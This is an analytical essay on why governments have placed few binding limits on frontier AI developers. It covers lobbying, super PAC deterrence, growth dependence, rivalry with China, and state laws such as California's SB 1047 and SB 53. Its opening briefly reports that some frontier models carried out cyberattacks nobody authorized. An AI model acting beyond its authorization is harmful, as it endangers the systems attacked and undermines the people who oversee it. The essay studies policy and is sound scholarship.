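# Why governments have restrained AI developers so little: political economy explanations

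## What state restraint means, and four explanations for its weakness

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are known in AI policy as frontier developers. By late 2026 the newest models could solve long technical problems on their own, and some had carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Governments have still put few binding limits on these companies. In the United States, home to most of them, no federal statute requires a developer to seek permission before training or releasing a model. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 is voluntary.

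Political economy, the study of how economic interests and political institutions affect each other, offers four explanations for this record: lobbying by the AI industry, legislators' fear of the industry's election spending, governments' need for the investment AI brings, and competition with China.

State restraint means binding government action that limits, conditions, delays or can stop the development or release of frontier AI models. "State" covers government at any level, including Illinois, the US federal government and the European Union. The term excludes a company's own decision to hold back a model. It also excludes rules about a data center's water use or noise, which may cost a developer money but don't concern what its models can do.

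### Degrees of restraint

Voluntary commitments rank lowest on the scale, and strictly speaking don't belong on it, because a company can abandon them. In November 2023 ten governments, the European Union and the leaders of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed cooperation on testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is also voluntary. It lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. A developer that sees no advantage in this can opt out, as The Next Web pointed out in *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

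But a government request can put pressure on a company without being an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June 2026 because the government asked it to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly complained that the process wasn't optimal. Two weeks before his complaint, the same government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models, so whether OpenAI complied voluntarily is partly a matter of judgment.

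Disclosure duties are the mildest form of legally binding restraint. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating frontier developers. It requires them to publish their safety practices and report significant safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies still decide what to release, but outsiders can see more of how they decide, and a company that hides a significant safety incident breaks the law.

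Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI developers. Each year, an independent third party must review whether the developer has complied with the state's AI safety act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that the requirement starts in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Violations of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Three million dollars is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins, so the penalty alone is unlikely to change many decisions. An audit that finds a company complied with the act also doesn't show that its model is safe.

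Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, so any delay falls on the company. Regulators treat new medicines this way. Under disclosure and audit rules, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless an official intervenes. In Executive Order 14409, the White House expressly disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

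The strongest degree of restraint is the power to halt a model, and the US government used it ten days after Trump signed that order. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month in exchange for Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

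The June episode shows that governments don't always move through the degrees of restraint in order. Washington had no licensing regime for frontier models, yet it stopped two of them within a day, using powers that Congress had written for exports. Such a power is strong while it lasts, but it isn't based on a published standard for what makes a model unsafe. Some proposals for the incoming Congress would put more stable powers into statute. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

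### The turn of 2025

Governments started with modest restraints. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required AI companies to share information about their technologies with the federal government before the public could use them, according to the National Law Review's summary. In the same week, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and the need for governments to work together, but the declaration was not binding.

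Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The next day, several companies announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. On January 23 Trump signed a replacement order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated purpose is to keep the country's lead in AI. The hosts of the February summit in Paris dropped "safety" from the title used earlier in the series. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*.

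The White House set out the new priorities most fully in July, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). *White House unveils AI Action Plan* (Andrews) places the plan within a marked shift of tone toward American dominance in the face of competition from China. The change in priorities removed one binding duty and a good deal of the expectation of restraint, but it did not dismantle a working system because none existed.

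The plan also suggested that the federal government stop funding states with burdensome AI rules, News From The States reported. That would put pressure on state laws without affecting their validity. Preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, goes further. Congress can preempt with a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A ceiling with few federal rules leaves developers with almost no rules. In July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Construction Dive. Trump returned to the subject in December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

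### Four explanations

The lobbying explanation holds that restraint is weak because a few firms with much at stake out-organize a public whose members each have little. A licensing rule might cost one developer billions while only slightly reducing each citizen's chance of disaster, so the developer hires lobbyists and the citizen does nothing. If this goes far enough, it becomes regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the interests of the regulated industry rather than the public's. Capture can occur even when there are many rules, since a large developer may welcome an expensive audit that its smaller competitors can't afford. Whether a law counts against the explanation therefore depends on what it makes the largest firms do, not on its mere existence.

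The electoral deterrence explanation is that legislators avoid restraining AI developers because they fear well-funded opposition at the next election. That opposition can come from a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It can run advertisements against a legislator until election day. Lobbyists try to persuade legislators, but a super PAC only has to make them fear that disagreeing will lose them their seats. If the threat works, the super PAC needs to spend little, because one legislator's defeat can deter many others from introducing bills. Deterrence therefore becomes harder to observe as it gets stronger, because it leaves less spending and fewer bills on record.

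Growth dependence could weaken state restraint even if no AI firm lobbied. Governments need the investment and growth that AI firms supply. Finance ministers can see this in the figures, and firms that could build elsewhere don't need to point it out. The $500 billion Stargate announcement gives an idea of the sums officials have in mind, though that figure is planned rather than actual spending.

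According to the rivalry explanation, governments fear that slowing their own firms would give the lead to a rival state, chiefly China. In his foreword to the Action Plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The explanation can hold even if China would not overtake a more cautious America, as long as officials believe it would. The same fear gives officials reason to loosen the rules on domestic firms, but to tighten them wherever a model or a chip might reach Chinese hands.

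Public attention affects how well some of these pressures work. An issue's salience is how much it matters to voters when they judge politicians, which is different from their opinion on the issue. A large majority can favor strict AI rules and still vote on grocery prices. Low salience helps lobbyists because voters don't punish legislators who give way to them. In one exit poll from November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined two subjects, and a voter who is angry about a nearby data center may have no view on whether the government should be able to stop a model.

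The explanations part company over where restraint should be weakest and what would revive it.

| Explanation | Where restraint should be weakest | What should bring it back | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | On rules that cost a few large firms a lot, while few voters are watching | Higher salience, organized opponents, or a split among the firms | A legislature imposes costly rules on a united industry while salience is low |
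| Electoral deterrence | Among legislators who face a close race soon, in countries that allow unlimited outside spending | Candidates whom AI-funded groups attack win anyway, or other donors match the money | Retiring legislators, and those in countries with tight spending limits, are just as reluctant |
| Growth dependence | Where AI investment makes up much of economic growth and could move elsewhere | A slump in AI investment, or growth from other industries | A government that relies heavily on AI investment imposes lasting restraint, or one with little of it is equally lax |
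| Rivalry | In national governments that see themselves in a close race, on measures that slow their own firms | A lead that looks safe, or an agreement with China that each side can verify | A government refuses restraint at home for fear of China while it sells China the means to catch up |

Some of these conditions would occur together. A crash in AI investment, for example, would reduce both growth dependence and the budgets of lobbyists and super PACs. If restraint returned after a crash, it would be hard to tell which of these changes had mattered.

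### Accounts that do not turn on interests

Officials may also hold back for reasons unrelated to money, votes or China. Some may sincerely doubt the risk. Vance's Paris speech is easy to read that way, but by the summer of 2026 doubt does not explain the administration as a whole well. On June 30 CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported, and officials who thought the models harmless would have had little reason to block two of them. But an official can fear what foreign hackers might do with a model and still dismiss the idea that it might escape its developer's control.

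Officials with a deregulatory ideology would restrain AI developers little even if the industry had no lobby. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The think tank prefers permissionless innovation, which allows inventors to proceed without asking first. Around the time of Executive Order 14409, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, as King & Spalding noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ideology may explain why the administration generally avoids restraining developers, but it does not explain why the same administration forced two models off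 the market on June 12.

Another explanation is that governments lack expertise. A government that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will struggle to write a rule that separates them. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model needs special treatment, which suggests that the government had no agreed measure in June 2026. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. But lack of expertise explains the absence of licensing much better than the absence of a reporting duty. Officials need little expertise to demand information from companies, and governments learn from that information. Biden's order included such a demand, but Trump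 revoked the order.

Finally, officials may have judged that early rules would do more harm than good. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors light-touch regulation that meets the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The case for waiting is serious because early rules can write a mistaken picture of the technology into law, and officials can use a power to stop models against a company they dislike.

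Anthropic's account of June 2026 gives some support to that last worry. The company wrote that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims. But it still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent and fair process. An argument against arbitrary power supports a well-drafted law at least as much as it supports having no law.

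Belief and interest are hard to separate. A governor whose state depends on data center construction has a strong incentive to find the skeptics persuasive, and may sincerely agree with them.

### When one decision fits several accounts

Trump regards the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press. His view combines rivalry with growth dependence, so we can't tell from his refusals to regulate which weighs more. The opening paragraph of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also draws on ideology. In it, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to the refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and the growth of investment to his own cuts to bureaucracy.

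Official texts are also biased evidence, because politicians readily cite China and jobs, but none will write in a preamble that a donor asked for the clause or that an advertising campaign frightened him. Preambles alone would therefore provide plenty of evidence for rivalry and growth dependence and none for lobbying or deterrence, whichever explanations were true. Evidence for lobbying and deterrence has to come from other sources, such as the timing of meetings, changes to a bill's text, or the votes legislators cast after deciding to retire.

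Cases are informative when the explanations predict different outcomes, as they do for chip exports. A government that fears above all for its lead over China should refuse to sell it advanced AI chips, but should allow the sales if it gives way to lobbying. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. This does not cleanly refute the rivalry explanation, because an official could argue that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware.

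Comparisons between governments help for the same reason. Britain and the European Union have no super PACs, so reluctance there needs another explanation. American governors meet lobbyists and want data centers, but they don't run foreign policy, so the contrast between strict state laws and a permissive federal government seems to support the rivalry explanation. Party differences complicate that comparison. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, had partisan reasons to act where a Republican president would not. When he signed his state's law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, as WTTW News reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

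The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide another way to compare these explanations. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and hold the Senate 56 to 44. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Londono expects any AI bill to need that margin. If Congress passes a binding law on frontier models and Trump vetoes it, legislators' fear of super PACs can't explain the failure, and the cause must be whatever influenced the president. If the bill dies in committee despite those majorities, lobbyists and super PACs again become the more likely cause.

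## Lobbying over state frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures are the best place to test the lobbying explanation because they wrote binding rules for frontier developers, which gave companies specific bills to oppose. California's legislature passed the first such bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that are weaker than that bill in most respects. How much of the weakening we should attribute to lobbying depends partly on what interest-group theory predicts.

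### How a small group can beat a large one

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it because every member enjoys the result whether or not they helped achieve it, so each has reason to leave the work to others. Small groups have less of this problem because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify acting alone.

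A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a licensing rule would cost each of five developers $200 million, or $1 billion in all, and spare each of 40 million residents $50 of expected harm, or $2 billion in all. The rule is worth having. But if one developer can raise the chance of defeating it by ten percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbyists, that developer saves an expected $20 million, so the spending is worthwhile even if the other four contribute nothing. A resident who gives $20 to the campaign for the rule might raise its chances by one in a million, which is worth 0.005 cents to her, given the $50 at stake. She and nearly all the other residents therefore give nothing, and their side raises almost no money despite having twice as much at stake.

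George Stigler argued in 1971 that officials want votes and money, industries want favorable rules, and the two sides trade. He concluded that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that this regulation works mainly to its advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) relies on that conclusion to argue against writing special laws for new technologies. Stigler had in mind rules that established firms welcome, such as licenses that keep competitors out.

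Sam Peltzman added voters to the theory a few years later. A politician who does an industry a favor gains its support but loses some from the people who pay for the favor. Groll and O'Halloran (2025) summarize this line of work in *Delegation and Lobbying*: policy reflects the balance between votes gained and votes lost at the margin. An industry therefore seldom gets everything it wants. For AI, Peltzman's version predicts laws that leave out the provisions that are expensive for the industry, and tougher laws when more voters are paying attention.

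Groll and O'Halloran also present a model that shows why spending can be a poor measure of influence. A regulator proposes a rule, and the industry then decides how hard to lobby to weaken it. The final rule has strictness x − β/(2α), where x is the strictness the regulator would like, β is the burden that each unit of lobbying puts on the regulator, and α is the cost of lobbying to the industry. If x is 10, α is 1 and β is 4, the rule ends up at 8, and the industry puts in 8 units of lobbying to get it there. If β rises to 20, the rule ends up at 0. The regulator expects a heavy burden from lobbying, so it proposes nothing the industry would object to, and the industry doesn't need to lobby.

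### What researchers have found about capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, as the fight over California's first bill was beginning, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

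| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers, or supplying the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and publicizing helpful ones | 9 |
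| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried about rules that are too weak or nonexistent. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One think-tank economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter in a business where a training run can cost a billion dollars.

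Most interviewees also did not think that US policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Their interviews can't establish either condition in a particular case. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting are useful evidence that well-placed people consider it important, but we can't infer from them how many clauses it removed from a bill.

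In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The technology industry supplied the largest group of witnesses. Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

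Her best evidence is how the claims changed when others repeated them. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senators that his company hoped to help cure cancer and address climate change one day, but that its current systems could not do these things. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. He also said he did not expect a pause in AI development.

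That shows senators and executives using the same language, but senators may have picked it up elsewhere. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a call for a pause, told the same subcommittee that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Altman used the first hearing to propose a federal agency to license powerful models, so if industry witnesses had simply dictated the agenda, Congress would have spent 2023 drafting a licensing law.

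Two newer studies offer mixed evidence of corporate influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large AI events for signs of such influence and found 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After they adjusted for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, which counts against the worry that companies might swamp regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. But most of the channels that Wei's interviewees stressed, unlike comments, are not public.

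### What companies spend in Washington

Lobbying spending is the easiest part of companies' influence to count because federal law makes them disclose it. In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic spent at least $50,000 and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Both had registered to lobby for the first time that year. Meta spent $5.1 million in the same quarter. OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

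The newcomers' spending has since multiplied. Axios reported the figures for the second quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025) and the third (*Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a quarterly spending record in July to September 2026, the period covered by the latest filings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

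| Company | Early figure | 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 (Q3 2023) | $910,000 (Q2) | $2.11 million (Q3 2026) |
| OpenAI | $380,000 (all of 2023) | $620,000 (Q2) | $1.53 million (Q3 2026) |
| Nvidia | $640,000 (all of 2024) | $4.9 million or about $6 million (full year) | $2.15 million (Q3 2026) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $120,000 (Q3 2023) | $790,000 (Q2) | $1.3 million (Q3 2025) |

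Anthropic now spends about $2 million a quarter on lobbying, and Microsoft has spent at least that much every quarter since 2021, according to figures in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Meta still spent the most of the large technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Across all industries, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

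Nvidia reports its spending under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law, so Infobae warns against exact comparisons. Infobae puts Nvidia's spending for 2025 at $6 million, but *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $4.9 million. These federal totals exclude state lobbying in California, New York and Illinois, donations to super PACs, and grants to universities. A company's influence through its trade associations is even harder to trace, although a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI.

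Spending figures also don't show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill in its filing may support it or oppose it. Anthropic, one of the biggest spenders in the table, has publicly backed state AI laws. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was not quite right when he complained, according to Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. To see what lobbying achieved, we have to look at what happened to the bills.

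### California's first attempt

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

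The bill's central provision was its standard of care, which came from negligence law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says the most prominent American AI bills relied on that body of law. If a customer used a model to cause a catastrophe, a court could have ruled that the developer had not been careful enough, and that ruling could have cost the developer far more than any filing requirement.

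OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

Anthropic took a middle position and won changes to the bill. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and objected to the state prescribing safety measures before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers. He also let the attorney general seek penalties only where harm had happened or was imminent, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar "reasonable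 care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether anyone used a model in a risky setting.

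### What survived in the laws that passed

A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. By then, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite much of it, and they enacted the changes in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 later that year.

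| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Audits for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
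| Liability and release | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No new standard of care; developer decides on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release | Developer decides on release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
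| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Required for significant incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change is clearest in the penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. In New York, the maximum penalty fell by 90% between the legislature's vote and the final text.

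SB 53 omitted SB 1047's shutdown capability requirement and standard of care. Wiener added an audit requirement to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, to take effect in 2030, but removed it in the final weeks. The final version requires California's large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents, and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalize practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. OpenAI did not endorse it and urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already cooperate with federal or European authorities.

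New York's bill lost its strongest parts after the vote. As passed, it barred the release of high-risk models, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, objected that such state laws would slow American progress and help China, and it had begun to spend against Bores. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz objected to state laws in general because a patchwork of them would make compliance difficult. Hochul's changes went a long way toward meeting these objections by removing the ban on release and bringing the text much closer to California's, although New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the law but still called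 for a federal one.

New York's procedure may have helped the companies. The governor can negotiate changes privately with legislative leaders, sign the bill, and have the legislature pass the changes the following year. Lobbyists who lose a public vote in June then have six months to persuade the governor.

Illinois legislators set penalties that match New York's final ones, but they also required the independent audit that California had dropped from its bill. At the time, the White House was trying to override state AI laws.

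### Did lobbying weaken the laws?

The sequence of changes fits the lobbying explanation well. The changes removed most of the duties that would have cost the largest developers the most, while keeping those that cost little. We can match some of the August 2024 edits to a company's letter.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also suggests that the cost to companies mattered more in 2024 than he admitted in his veto message. He complained that the bill was too narrow because it ignored smaller models, yet SB 53, which he later signed, was even narrower. It kept the same computing threshold and exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, but it cost the companies it covered less.

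But a governor may care about cost without being lobbied. Newsom noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He could judge their value to the state himself, and growth dependence would then explain his concern about cost.

Expert advice is just as hard to classify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, publicly opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm open-source developers and academic research. Newsom later chose her to help lead the panel whose report shaped SB 53. She had also founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, though this doesn't mean her objections were insincere. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already share their views rather than pay anyone to change them. In such cases, the industry benefits even though the agreement is sincere.

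It is harder to explain why laws passed at all, with help from some of the companies they bind. The same former staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs hardly rise and its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 looks like that kind of law, since a developer that already publishes a detailed safety framework loses almost nothing, while a large rival that publishes less has to change its practices. Stigler's version of the theory would instead explain Anthropic's support as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, but the $500 million threshold largely rules that out because it exempts startups from the main duties.

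It's also possible that Anthropic's leaders simply think the rules are a good idea. The company ended up hesitantly favorable to SB 1047, which is some evidence for this because the bill would have exposed it to real liability. But the changes Anthropic requested also weakened the bill, and a sponsor has more reason to accept edits from a company that might endorse the result than from one that wants to defeat the bill.

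The lobbying explanation has the most trouble with the audits in Illinois, where the legislature put a new recurring cost on the biggest developers after two larger states had declined to. Peltzman would say that voters were paying more attention by 2026, which made giving in to the industry politically riskier. That may be so, but if a weak law shows that lobbying worked and a stronger one shows that voters were watching, the theory fits any result. We can test it only if we measure public attention separately, before we look at the law. Judging by these bills, lobbying explains which duties disappeared much better than it explains why three states legislated at all.

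### Would a strong regulator be captured too?

Some opponents of these bills use capture theory to argue against them. If industries steer their regulators, they say, lobbyists would try to control a powerful AI agency, and the public is better off without one. Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the most careful version of this argument.

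He argues first that developers know far more about their models than any official does, so a regulator will tend to defer to them even if nobody behaves corruptly. He worries more about doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, who all stand to lose if AI can do their work. A single agency with power over frontier models would give each of them one place to lobby for delay, or for rules requiring a licensed professional to check AI output. He adds that Congress might not fund the agency. The Commerce Department's export control bureau lacks money and works with outdated computers, even though both parties often support the chip rules it enforces.

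Ball proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and if a developer met its certifier's standards, victims could not sue it over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 and which remained under discussion in 2026, would similarly offer developers protection in court in exchange for certification. AB 1405, from the same two-year session, would, as introduced, require AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill would restrain developers in the way SB 1047 would have.

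A developer that can choose among several certifiers will be tempted by the most lenient, and a certifier that loses clients goes out of business. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on the government body that authorizes the certifiers, and companies can lobby that body too. If that body fails, the public ends up worse off than under a captured agency, because the public has also given up the right to sue over misuse.

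Critics of special AI laws disagree about what should replace them. Dickinson would rely on the ordinary law of negligence, contract and fraud, partly because the largest companies can't easily rewrite it. Ball thinks negligence is poorly suited to cases of misuse, because almost anything a person might do with a highly intelligent machine is in some sense foreseeable.

His warning about a single chokepoint also applies much more to licensing than to the laws states have passed. No state official in California or Illinois can hold up a model because the doctors' lobby complained. A duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor creates little power for outside groups to capture.

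Groll and O'Halloran suggest a remedy for capture by the industry. In their model, a legislature that expects lobbying to soften its regulator can choose a regulator who is stricter than the legislature. If legislators want a strictness of 8 and expect lobbying to reduce it by 2, they should appoint someone who wants 10. But the industry also lobbies legislators while they are deciding what kind of regulator to create. Wiener had already dropped the Frontier Model Division from his bill before it reached Newsom's desk.

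## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

A company that can't stop an AI law in California or Illinois can still ask the federal government to override it. A single federal statute could override existing AI laws and block new ones in all fifty states. Since May 2025, supporters of overriding state laws have tried a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a bipartisan safety bill. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute.

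Some of these attempts were much more visible to the public than others, so they are useful for testing a theory about when businesses get the policies they want.

### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper set out the theory in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, and Culpepper argued that this was because voters weren't paying attention. In what he called quiet politics, where an issue is technical and obscure, politicians and journalists depend on managers for expertise, and much of the work happens in informal committees where managers have seats.

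Politics becomes noisy when the public starts to care about an issue, as it did about executive pay. A politician can then win votes by opposing business, and expertise and access count for less. Business still wins some noisy fights, but it loses many more. Culpepper measured an issue's salience by its press coverage, so he didn't have to infer public attention from the outcome.

His theory predicts that preemption will advance through long bills, agency proceedings and private letters, but fail when legislators must cast a recorded vote on it as a separate bill.

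### Two defeats in Congress

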